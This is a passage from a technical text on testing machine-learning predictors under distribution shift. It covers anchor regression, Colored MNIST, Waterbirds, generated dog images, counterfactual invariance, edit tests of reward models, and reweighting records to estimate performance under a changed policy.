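If the interventions are limited in strength and none of them cuts the link between the spurious feature and the outcome, another predictor can have a lower worst-case risk than the causal one. Suppose the variance of the thermometer's noise can rise to at most q. The best linear predictor then gives X2 a weight of 10/(10 + q) and X1 the rest, and its worst-case error is 10q/(10 + q).

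| Largest variance of the noise in X2 | Least squares | Causal predictor | Best predictor for this limit | Its weight on X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 82.7 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.09 |
| No limit | Infinite | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At a limit of 12, the first two predictors have the same worst-case error, and a compromise between them has little more than half that error. As the limit rises, the best weight on the thermometer falls towards zero, so the best predictor approaches the causal one.

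Christiansen and colleagues credit earlier work on linear models with showing that other predictors can outperform the causal one under bounded interventions. They themselves show that if a predictor's worst-case risk is no higher than the causal function's, the mean squared difference between the two predictions is at most four times the variance of the part of Y that the causal function does not explain. In the three-variable model this bound is 40. The compromise predictor for a limit of 12 differs from the causal predictor by at most 4.5, so the bound can be very loose.

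### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose *anchor regression*, which lets a developer choose a compromise by specifying how strong a shift to guard against. The method needs an *anchor*, a recorded variable that affects the others but is not affected by any of them, such as where or when the data were collected.

Their worked example resembles the exercise example with an anchor added. Let A be a person's town, coded as 1 or −1 with equal probability, H their health, X their exercise and Y their fitness:

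- X = A + H + noise.
- Y = X + 2H + noise.

H and the two noise terms each have variance 1. People in the first town exercise more for reasons unrelated to their health.

For a rule that predicts Y as bX, the method splits the errors into two parts. One is the average error in each town, and the other is the variation around that average. Ordinary least squares counts both parts equally, while anchor regression multiplies the squared town averages by a number γ (gamma) chosen by the developer. In this example it minimises

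(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)².

The solution is b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), which equals 5/3, the least-squares weight, when γ = 1. As γ grows, b approaches 1, the causal weight.

Suppose that everybody in the test data exercises t units more than the training average, whichever town they live in. The mean squared error is then the same expression with t² in place of γ. Minimising the expression for γ = 5 is therefore the same as minimising the worst-case error over all shifts of up to √5 (about 2.24) units. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a general version of this equivalence for linear models. The errors below come from the equations above.

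| Shift in X | Least squares (b = 1.67) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 (b = 1.29) | Causal rule (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 2.24 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 3.46 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5 |

Least squares is best for small shifts, the causal rule for large ones, and anchor regression for a considerable range in between. Anchor regression remains better than the causal rule up to a shift of about 3.46, well beyond the strength of 2.24 for which the developer tuned it.

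The guarantee covers only shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. If the anchor also affects the outcome Y or a hidden variable, the guarantee covers shifts in those too. This makes the method more general than a search for the causal predictor, but some of the shifts it guards against are then not valid interventions, because they act directly on Y.

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, don't use an anchor or assume a linear causal model. They compare two training environments and guard against larger versions of the differences between them, where γ again sets how large. They warn that as γ grows, their predictor approaches the causal predictor only under additional conditions.

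The three-variable model shows that robustness to the shifts seen in training does not protect against a shift in another mechanism. If the two environments have s = 10 and s = 20, the formula gives a limiting weight of 0 on X1 and 1 on X2, so the predictor relies entirely on the thermometer. This is sensible for the training shifts, since the thermometer's noise had a variance of 1 in both environments while the variance of the noise in Y doubled. But if the thermometer sticks at zero, the predictor's error at s = 10 is 20, twice that of the causal predictor.

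Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study this problem for linear models with hidden confounding. If the test shifts are in directions that did not vary in training, the training data are compatible with several values of the worst-case risk. They therefore minimise the largest of these values and prove that existing robust methods are not optimal in this situation.

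### Is an unbounded worst case realistic?

Rothenhäusler and colleagues object that shifts are seldom arbitrarily large in practice, so a predictor built to survive any shift gives up accuracy for protection that is rarely needed. In their example, the causal rule's error on unshifted data is 5, against 3.2 for least squares. The gap is much larger in the three-variable model, where the errors are 10 and 0.91. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) also notes that a causal solution may lack predictive power, and proposes a method that allows for more uncertainty in spurious directions than in causal ones.

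Considering the worst case over a limited set of interventions is only useful if the limit is right. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a predictor tuned to a set of interventions has a worst-case risk no higher than the causal function's if the test interventions all belong to that set. If some fall outside it, the tuned predictor can be worse. For example, the compromise predictor tuned to noise variances up to 12 has an error of 23.6 if the variance is 100. It does worse than the causal predictor, which requires no such limit, once the variance exceeds 34.

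In some applications, people also have a reason to push the inputs as far as they can. The car insurer's customers will change whatever lowers their premium, and the insurer may not know how far they will go. Kühne and colleagues point out that the worst-case risk is an upper limit on the insurer's loss whatever the customers want, though the actual loss may be much smaller.

The objection is persuasive as advice on which predictor to deploy, but it is a weaker argument against a test. The least-squares predictor does worse than the causal one when the thermometer reads 3.3 units too high, which is less than one standard deviation of its normal readings (about 4.6). A tester can therefore find the weakness without using a reading as extreme as 1,000,000. An extreme test is still a good way to detect dependence on a feature, as long as nobody treats the resulting error as a forecast of performance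 in use.

### What a tester has to state

A test result means little unless the tester says which mechanism changed, in which direction and by how much. Without these details, the least-squares predictor could be called "robust to shifts in the inputs" after a test that changed only X1. Naming the mechanism also lets readers check whether the intervention was valid and see which dependencies the test could have revealed.

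The direction matters because the same feature can change in harmless and harmful ways. The least-squares predictor still beats the causal one when the thermometer registers half the temperature, with an error of 5.9 against 10, but it does far worse when the thermometer's sign is reversed. Li's two test sets differ in the same way, and a benchmark's shift can show that a shortcut does harm only if it meets a similar condition.

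The most useful way to report the effect of shift size is to plot error against shift strength, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues and Kühne and colleagues do. The curve shows where one predictor starts to do better than another, and readers can compare that point with the shifts they expect, perhaps estimated from past data. An error reported at only one strength can depend heavily on an arbitrary choice. If the tester sets the thermometer 3 units too high, the least-squares predictor has the lower error, 8.3 against 10. At 4 units, its error is 14.1, which is higher than the other predictor's.

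## Building tests by altering images and text

Testers who make their own data can decide part of the causal graph instead of having to argue for it, as they would with found data. If a program colours each image by a fixed rule, the tester knows what the colour depends on and can change the rule without affecting the process behind the label. Such data are artificial, however. More natural images and texts usually come from tools that the tester controls less completely, so there is more to check.

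### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a simple example, Colored MNIST, from the MNIST digits. Their program has four steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, Y.
3. Copy Y into a colour code, then flip the code with a probability that depends on the environment.
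4. Colour the image red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The probability in step 3 is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. Most images with label 1 are therefore red in the training environments and green in the test environment.

The graph is a chain from shape to label to colour. It matches the three-variable model, with shape in place of altitude and colour in place of the thermometer reading. Only step 3 differs between environments. A picture of a 7 has label 1 with probability 0.75 in all three environments, so the test is valid even under the strict definition. The mix of digits and the frequency of each label also stay the same, so only the colours can explain a drop in accuracy.

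Because the program sets every probability, we can work out the best possible accuracy of any rule. A rule that uses only the shape can at best recover the preliminary label, which agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every environment. A rule that uses only the colour is right whenever step 3 does not flip the code.

| Share of colours flipped | Colour alone | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|
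| 10% (second training environment) | 90% | 75% |
| 20% (first training environment) | 80% | 75% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% (test environment) | 10% | 75% |

The two rules are equally accurate when step 3 flips 25% of the colours. A test with 24% flips would be a valid intervention and a shift from both training environments, but the colour rule would still be more accurate by one percentage point. With 50% flips, colour carries no information about the label, so the colour rule does no better than guessing. Removing the association is therefore enough to show that relying on it does harm, although reversing it makes the drop in accuracy much larger.

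Using shape as well as colour cannot improve accuracy on the training data. If the two training environments are the same size, step 3 flips 15% of the colours overall, so following the colour gives the right label 85% of the time. When shape and colour point to different labels, the colour is right 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule always follows the colour. The shape affects only the probability that the rule's prediction is right, which is 94% when the two features agree and 65% when they don't.

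ERM therefore does not push a network to classify by shape. A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM was 87.4% accurate in the training environments and 17.1% accurate in the test environment. The training accuracy is above 85%, presumably because the network memorised some of the training images. The test accuracy is above 10%, so the network did not always follow the colour. A network trained on grey versions of the images reached 73.0% in the test environment, close to the ceiling of 75%, and one trained with IRM reached 66.9%.

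The design depends on the label noise in step 2. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly, and a classifier could use colour a little without making mistakes, as in Li's case of a perfect stable input. But in most photographs the object's shape almost determines the label, so the test is better suited to comparing training methods than to predicting how often an ordinary image classifier will fail.

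A tester who had only the finished training images could produce the same test distribution by keeping every image whose colour and label disagree and discarding most of the others, so that those left make up 10% of the total. Selecting on the label and one of its effects is harmless here because the flips in step 3 are independent of both shape and label, so the filter acts only on the noise in the colour. But a tester needs to know how the program works to be sure of that.

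### Birds on new backgrounds

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the same idea to photographs. They took a collection of bird pictures that comes with an outline of each bird, cut the birds out, and pasted each one onto a photograph of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The resulting data set, Waterbirds, is used to test whether a model can tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird have the matching background, compared with half in the test set. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the numbers of images.

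| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images and 22% of the test images, so there is hardly any label shift. The main change is the rule that assigns backgrounds.

For each classifier, Sagawa and colleagues report the accuracy in the worst of the four groups and an average accuracy. The average weights the test groups by their shares of the training set, so it estimates accuracy without a shift. A network trained by ERM had an average accuracy of 97.3% but only 60.0% in its worst group. A classifier that used only the background would average 95.0% while getting every image in two groups wrong. A high average is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned to recognise birds.

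Another version of the same network, trained for a single pass through the training data, had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, close to the figures for the background alone. A third version, trained with a heavy penalty on large weights, reached 95.7% and 21.3%. The average accuracies of the three versions lie within four points of each other, but their worst-group accuracies range from 6.7% to 60.0%. Sagawa and colleagues raised the worst-group accuracy after a single pass to 86.0% by minimising the largest loss among the groups instead of the average loss, but this method requires knowing the group of every training image.

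Making the images also gives the tester enough examples of rare combinations. If the test set had the same proportions as the training set, only about 68 of its images would show waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about 6 points. With 642 such images, the standard error is about 2 points. Sagawa and colleagues note that they could not do the same for their other data sets. In one, a collection of celebrity photographs used for recognising blond hair, the test set contains only 180 blond men.

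Pasting can leave unnatural edges and lighting, which might make an image harder to classify. But Sagawa and colleagues pasted all the birds, including those on matching backgrounds, so these flaws are unlikely to explain much of the gap between groups. If they had compared pasted images with untouched photographs, the flaws could have explained more of the gap.

According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. The training and test sets share this error, so it does not invalidate the change of background, but it can distort the results of a further test that changes the mix of species. In the same paper, shifting the species within the rare groups raised the worst-group accuracy of two training methods instead of lowering it, which the paper attributes to the wrong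 labels.

### Generated dogs

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated whole images for *Spawrious* instead of pasting parts of images together. The data set has 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings: beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow. A program filled in a text template with a breed, a setting and details such as pose and time of day, and the image generator Stable Diffusion produced a picture from the text. A second model then captioned each picture, and Lynch and colleagues kept only those whose captions contained important keywords, such as "dog".

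They built two kinds of test. In the one-to-one tests, each breed mostly appears against its own background in training. In the hard version, 97% of the bulldog pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other are set in the jungle, and the rest are set on a beach. Dachshunds are mostly on mountains, Labradors in snow and corgis in the desert. In the test set, all the bulldogs are on mountains, the dachshunds in snow, the Labradors in the desert and the corgis in the jungle. A classifier that relied on the background would get all of them wrong.

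In the many-to-many tests, pairs of breeds share pairs of backgrounds. In the hard version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and in snow during training, while Labradors and corgis appear only on mountains and in deserts. The test set swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. In training, the background narrows the choice to two breeds, so a classifier also has to learn something about the dogs. But a classifier that used the background to choose the pair and the dog's appearance to choose within it would classify every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly.

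Lynch and colleagues compared ERM with five methods designed to cope with shifts, using the image networks ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50. All the methods were 98–99% accurate on test images from the training distribution, but much less accurate on the shifted test sets, though still above the 25% expected from guessing.

| Test | ERM, ResNet18 | ERM, ResNet50 | Best of six methods, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
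| One-to-one, easy | 72.2% | 77.5% | 89.7% |
| One-to-one, medium | 69.9% | 76.6% | 81.1% |
| One-to-one, hard | 65.7% | 71.3% | 80.4% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 72.5% | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 51.4% | 53.1% | 67.8% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 47.0% | 58.7% | 68.9% |

The mistakes also suggest that the ERM classifier relied on the background. In the hard one-to-one test, its most common error was labeling dachshunds as Labradors. The test dachshunds stand in snow, which was the usual background for Labradors in training.

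Lynch and colleagues chose the splits for each difficulty level partly by how well an ERM classifier did on them, and they offer no theoretical reason why one split should be harder than another. ERM's low scores on the hard splits are therefore partly a result of this selection. They are good evidence that such failures exist, but not of how common the failures are among all possible ways of pairing breeds with backgrounds.

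The graph also differs from that of Colored MNIST. The breed is in the text before the picture exists, so the picture is an effect of the label. The label has no parents, and each breed is equally frequent in training and test, so changing the backgrounds is valid. But with no parents to use, a causal predictor could only guess. A good classifier should use the dog's appearance, an effect of the label that the tester intends to leave unchanged. The stable blanket includes unalterable effects of the outcome for the same reason.

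It is harder to establish that the generator changes only the background and not the dog. The tester controls the words in the prompt but not the pixels. If Stable Diffusion gives dogs in snow thicker coats, changing the background also changes the dogs, and some errors that seem to come from the background may come from the coats. A caption that mentions a dog does not confirm its breed either. A useful control is to train a classifier on pictures with every combination of breed and background. If it recognises the breeds equally well in every setting, the test images contain enough information about the dogs.

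### Editing a text or changing the corpus

Testers can change text data in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can edit individual texts, for example by replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review, and see whether the predicted sentiment changes. Or they can change the process that produced the corpus, for example by collecting reviews from a site whose users prefer different cuisines. Every review in the new corpus is naturally written, but the association between cuisine and rating may be different.

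Editing a text allows a direct comparison, because the two versions differ only in what the tester changed. But the share of predictions that change does not estimate the error rate in any real population, because the test does not measure how often such texts occur. A new corpus can provide that estimate, but it usually differs from the old one in several ways, which makes the cause of an error harder to find.

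The tester also needs a reason to keep the same label after an edit, and that reason depends on how the labels arose. If shoppers read a review and vote on whether it is helpful, the text is a cause of the label, so a tester who keeps the votes after an edit assumes that the shoppers would have voted the same way on the new text. If a reviewer chooses a star rating and then writes a text to explain it, no later edit can change the label. However, an edit can be formally valid and still useless. Replacing every "great" with "awful" leaves the reviewer's five stars in place, but no reader could recover them from the new text. A fair test must therefore also leave enough evidence of the label in the text.

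### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, precisely define what it means to pass such an edit test. Let Z be an attribute that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

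Because nobody can observe two versions of the same natural text, Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy on ordinary data that includes Z or a proxy for it. The correct condition depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

Suppose first that the label causes the text, as with star ratings and film reviews, and that Z is the genre. Replacing an actor's name with that of an actor known for a different genre should not change the predicted rating. Suppose also that 80% of the comedies in the corpus and 40% of the horror films have good ratings, perhaps because fans of comedies are more generous. A predictor that correctly classifies 90% of both good and bad reviews in each genre will predict a good rating for 74% of the comedies and 42% of the horror films. This gap is acceptable because the true ratings also differ between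 genres. The right check compares reviews with the same true rating, and among those the predictor is equally accurate for both genres.

Now suppose that the text causes the label, as with votes on whether a review is helpful, and that Z is the review's sentiment. For simplicity, let all the positive reviews be about books, all the negative ones be about clothes, and half of each be detailed. Book buyers click "helpful" more readily, so the chance that a review counts as helpful is as follows.

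| | Detailed | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (books) | 90% | 50% |
| Negative (clothes) | 50% | 10% |

A predictor that calls a review helpful whenever it is detailed ignores sentiment. It predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. But among the reviews that readers found helpful, it correctly classifies 64% of the positive ones and 83% of the negative ones. The check that was correct for film reviews would therefore wrongly show that this predictor is not invariant. The right check here compares the predictions for positive and negative reviews without grouping them by label.

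Veitch and colleagues prove both results. The second assumes that Z and the label are associated through a hidden common cause (here, the type of product). If the association instead comes from how the examples were selected, the correct check again groups the texts by label, provided that the association is *purely spurious*. An association is purely spurious if, once Z is known, the part of the text that Z does not affect is enough to predict the label.

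The causal direction between label and text is sometimes clear from the instructions given to annotators. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators were given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label causes the text. They often used words such as "never" in contradictions, and classifiers can learn this association. Sagawa and colleagues grouped the examples by label and by whether they contained such a word, and found that a language model trained by ERM averaged 82.5% accuracy but only 65.7% in its worst group.

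The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, which concerns each text. They concern only the distribution of predictions, so a predictor could meet them and still change its answer for many individual texts, as long as the changes cancel out overall.

### Experiments with shopping reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, using classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. In one experiment they tossed a coin for each review and altered the words "the" and "a" according to the result (for example, "the" became "thexxxxx"). They then selected reviews so that the coin toss was associated with the rating. Because they knew what they had altered, they could produce the other version of every review and check whether the prediction changed. A training penalty that matched the causal direction,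 comparing reviews with the same rating, reduced the share of predictions that changed to 1.4%. The best result with a penalty that did not match the causal direction was 2.8%, and this penalty also reduced accuracy when it was strong.

In another experiment, models predicted either a review's helpfulness (text causes label) or whether the product had the category tag "Clothing" (label causes text), with the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment. The experimenters edited the reviews by replacing positive adjectives with negative ones from a list, and vice versa. The matching penalty again made the predictions less sensitive to the edits. When the label caused the text, the wrong penalty made them more sensitive.

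They also changed the corpus while keeping the labels equally frequent. In training, the label and the sentiment had the same value, 0 or 1, in 30% of the reviews, and this share varied between test sets. In the helpfulness task, the classifier without a penalty did worse than chance when the share rose to 80%. The classifiers with a suitable penalty were less accurate on the training distribution but held up better on the others.

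To create this association in the helpfulness task, the experimenters set different thresholds for the number of votes that positive and negative reviews needed to count as "helpful". As with the pneumonia patients and intensive care, whether this change is valid depends on the graph. It is valid if and only if the graph includes the threshold as a parent of the label.

The theory links these two kinds of test. Veitch and colleagues consider corpora that share a causal graph and label frequencies but differ in the hidden common cause or in how examples are selected. They prove that, under further conditions, the most accurate counterfactually invariant predictor in one corpus is also the most accurate in the others. A change in selection is usually not a valid intervention, so this result covers some shifts that the earlier definitions exclude.

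Invariance can also be too strict. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful in any corpus. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment must ignore the detail that comes from enthusiasm, so it loses reliable information. Veitch and colleagues show that the best invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk if the association is purely spurious and some further conditions hold, but not in general. Deciding whether a dependence is spurious requires judgement about the application.

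### Edited answers and reward models

Edit tests have become useful for *reward models*, which score a language model's answer to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train language models and to choose between answers, so a reward model that favours an irrelevant feature can lead a language model to produce it. The standard test pairs a better answer with a worse one and counts how often the reward model scores the better one higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

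In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. They tested ten models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, all among the best on the original version. Accuracy fell substantially for both small and large models, in many cases to below 50%. Seven of the ten models output a score directly, and 18 of the 28 edits changed which of those seven was best.

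The clearest case comes from the mathematics problems in RewardBench, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer". A rule based only on this format would have perfect accuracy. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, which reduces that rule's accuracy to zero without changing the mathematics. The accuracy of one reward model fell from above 95% to 73%. This is the same design as Colored MNIST, with format in place of colour, and the drop is good evidence that the model relied partly on the format.

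Wu and colleagues also trained three reward models themselves. The first had standard training, the second had paraphrased answers as extra training examples, and the third had an additional penalty for giving different scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares the third model with the standard one.

| Type of question | Standard: original | Standard: edited | With penalty: original | With penalty: edited |
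|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy in all four categories, including under edits quite unlike paraphrases, and reduced it more than the extra examples did. But it also lowered accuracy on the original questions, and on safety questions the standard model was still more accurate after the edits. The size of the drop alone doesn't show this.

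How far a drop counts against a model depends on how well the edits preserved the right answer, and Wu and colleagues used several methods to ensure this:

- **Fixed templates.** Some edits only add quotation marks, or spaces around punctuation, so the meaning stays the same by construction.
- **Program behaviour.** For Python code, they shortened variable names, or added code after the final return statement, where it never runs. Neither change affects the result.
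- **Automatic similarity scores.** For texts that they translated into Spanish and back, converted to speech and back, or shortened by a word, they required a similarity of at least 0.7 according to a language model that compares sentences.
- **Small manual checks.** A language model, Llama-3-70B, wrote the paraphrases. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of edits by hand and say that they cannot strictly guarantee equivalence.

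A similarity score is the weakest of these safeguards when one word matters a great deal, because deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its wording. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) runs the same benchmark on reward models built from the Gemma and Qwen language models, and likewise notes that the more natural edits may not preserve meaning perfectly.

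Comparing rankings instead of scores provides some further protection. Quotation marks around an answer might justify a slightly lower score for style, but if both answers get them, the better one should still rank higher. This works less well for paraphrases, because the language model may improve the worse answer more than the better one. Paraphrasing reduced the standard model's accuracy on safety questions by 11.8 points, more than in any other category. A language model might soften a harmful answer while rewording it, so a tester should read those paraphrases before attributing the drop to the reward model.

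Some of the edits also test something other than reliance on a spurious feature. One replaces each letter of the prompt with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet. A reward model may fail this test because it cannot decode the prompt.

### Edits that change several attributes

A language model asked to change one attribute of a text will often change others. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives examples in which GPT-4o turned negative film reviews into positive ones and also corrected nearly all typos. If a reward model then gives the new version a higher score, the cause could be the sentiment, the spelling or both. A rewrite can also be inconsistent. One reviewer called a film the worst movie and, out of kindness, gave it a 2 instead of a 1. The rewritten version calls it the best movie but still gives it a 2.

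To solve this, Reber and colleagues propose rewriting twice. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for positive sentiment and 1 point for correct spelling. A negative review with typos scores 0. Rewriting it to be positive also removes the typos, so the rewrite scores 3, and comparing it with the original would put the effect of sentiment at 3 points. If the language model then makes the positive version negative again, the spelling stays correct and the score is 1. The two rewrites differ by 2 points, which is the true effect of sentiment. As with the pasted birds, both sides of the comparison have been through the same process.

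The second rewrite also shows whether the language model changed more than the sentiment. If it had changed only the sentiment, changing it back would restore the original distribution of scores. Reber and colleagues rewrote answers from a collection of dialogues, scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM, and found that the second rewrite did not restore the original distribution.

Rewriting twice provably gives the correct average effect under two main assumptions. First, the unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. If the language model also makes reviews longer when it makes them positive and shorter when it makes them negative, and the reward model gives a point for length, the two rewritten versions score 4 and 1, so the estimated effect is 3 points instead of 2. Second, the unintended changes must add the same amount to the score whatever the sentiment.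 A reward model that penalised typos only in positive reviews would violate this assumption.

The wording of the instruction also matters. Asking for a "more helpful" answer is a different intervention from asking for a more helpful answer with additional information, and the two may affect the score differently. Reber and colleagues therefore recommend reading the rewritten texts and revising the instruction until the intended attribute changes as it should, but they warn that reading catches unintended changes less reliably.

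Even a correct estimate shows only that a reward model responds to an attribute, not whether it should. A tester may have good reason to call a response to spelling or sentiment a flaw, but a reward model should respond to helpfulness because that is what it is meant to measure.

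## Estimating shifted performance when part of the graph is known

A program can recolour digits to create a shifted test set, but it can't create real patients, and collecting records from a second hospital can be slow and expensive. A tester with records from only one hospital can still estimate how a model would perform under some other conditions by giving some patients more weight than others. This requires knowing which mechanism might change and which variables feed into it, but not the rest of the causal graph.

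The example in this section comes from *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022). A model estimates whether a patient has a disease (Y) from the patient's age (A), whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test (O) and, if so, the result (L). Age and disease both influence whether the doctor orders the test, and the result depends on the disease. Doctors mostly test people who seem ill, so the order itself is evidence of disease, and the model will learn to use it.

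Another hospital may have a different testing policy. Moving to that policy replaces only the mechanism of O, and O is an effect of Y, so the change is a valid intervention under both definitions.

### Reweighting the patients

The probability of a complete patient record is a product of four mechanisms:

P(A) × P(Y | A) × P(O | A, Y) × P(L | O, Y).

A new testing policy replaces the third factor with some other distribution, Q(O | A, Y). If we divide the new product by the old one, everything else cancels:

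w = Q(O | A, Y) / P(O | A, Y).

This ratio is the record's *importance weight*, w. It is how many times more common such a record would be under the new policy. The expected loss under the new policy is therefore the average of w × loss over the old records. The tester has to know or estimate how doctors choose whom to test, but does not need a model of ages, diseases or test results. The tester does not need the predictive model either, if its loss on each patient is recorded.

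Suppose doctors test 20% of healthy patients, and a new policy would raise this to 50%. Each tested patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each untested one gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Among 1,000 healthy patients, the 200 tested now count as 500, and so do the 800 untested. If the model wrongly diagnoses the disease in 30% of the tested patients and 5% of the untested ones, it makes 60 + 40 = 100 mistakes under the old policy, an error rate of 10%. Under the new policy, the weighted count of mistakes is 150 + 25 = 175, an error rate of 17.5%.

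The estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 patients at a hospital that has the new policy, because it depends heavily on 200 patients in the original sample. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000² / (200 × 2.5² + 800 × 0.625²) = 640, or 64% of the original sample.

Larger shifts leave less.

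| Old testing rate | New testing rate | Weight if tested | Weight if untested | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 0.625 | 64% |
| 20% | 80% | 4 | 0.25 | 31% |
| 20% | 100% | 5 | 0 | 20% |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 0.51 | 4% |

In the last row, only 10 of the 1,000 healthy patients had the test, and each counts as 50. One more mistake among those 10 would raise the estimated error by five percentage points. If none of the patients had the test, no weighting can show how the model would perform on patients who had it.

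When several mechanisms shift at once, their weights multiply. If eight mechanisms each shifted enough to reduce the effective sample to 64% of its original size, all eight together would reduce it to about 3%. Shifts in continuous variables can reduce it even more. If age is normally distributed and its mean moves by d standard deviations, the effective sample is a fraction exp(−d²) of the original, which is 37% for one standard deviation and 1.8% for two. In Thams and colleagues' simulations of the laboratory example, the reweighted estimates stayed close to the true loss when the testing policy changed, but became extremely variable when the average age changed.

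All of this assumes that the tester knows the new policy. More often, the tester has only a rough idea of the policies a model might be used under and wants to know the worst error among them. It is then hard to say which policies are plausible enough to include.

### The worst subpopulation of a chosen size

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, ask the user for three things:

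- the *immutable* variables, whose distribution must stay the same;
- the *mutable* variables, whose distribution given the immutable ones may change;
- a share of the population, such as 50%.

The method then looks for the subpopulation of that size on which the model has the highest expected loss. Selection can depend only on the mutable and immutable variables, and it must take the same share of every group defined by the immutable variables. In the laboratory example, the order is mutable, and age and disease are immutable. The worst subpopulation therefore has the same distribution of age and disease as the whole sample, but a different pattern of testing.

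To see how this works, add some sick patients to the invented hospital. Half of all patients are sick, and doctors test 80% of the sick. The model misses the disease in 10% of the sick patients who have the test and 60% of those who don't. Its overall error is 15%. (For simplicity, age makes no difference to testing or to the errors here.)

If the share is 50%, the method keeps half of the healthy patients and half of the sick patients. The model does worse on healthy patients with a test, so the method keeps all of them (20% of the healthy group) and fills the remaining 30% with untested patients. The testing rate among the healthy patients it keeps is 20/50 = 40%. Among the sick, the model does worse on patients without a test, so the method keeps all of those, and the testing rate falls to 60%.

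| Share kept | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 80% | 15% |
| 80% | 25% | 75% | 16.9% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 22.5% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 26.3% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 45% |

Choosing a share is the same as setting a limit on the weights. With a share of 50%, no record can count more than twice, and with 20%, none can count more than five times.

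The result depends heavily on which variables are immutable. If the method could pick patients by whether the model was wrong about them, the worst 20% for a classifier with 80% accuracy would consist entirely of its mistakes. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let the distribution of all the features shift in a real diagnostic model, the worst 60% of the sample had a very different age distribution from the original, but the ages hardly changed when only test orders could shift.

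The tester has to estimate two functions from the data: the expected loss for each combination of mutable and immutable variables, and the cut-off, for each kind of patient, above which a record belongs to the worst share. Simple averages are enough when there are only a few categories, but with many or continuous variables the tester needs machine learning for both functions, and its errors can bias the answer. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore split the data into parts, estimate both functions for each part from the other parts, and correct the result using the actual losses of the selected patients. They prove that, under certain conditions, the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as it does for a simple average, and they show how to calculate confidence intervals.

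Performance on small shares remains difficult to estimate. The variance of the estimate grows roughly with the square of the limit on the weights, and the fitted functions may smooth over small groups with high losses, which makes the worst case look better than it is. The method also cannot estimate performance on events absent from the data. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency department records cannot be used to evaluate how a model would perform in intensive care.

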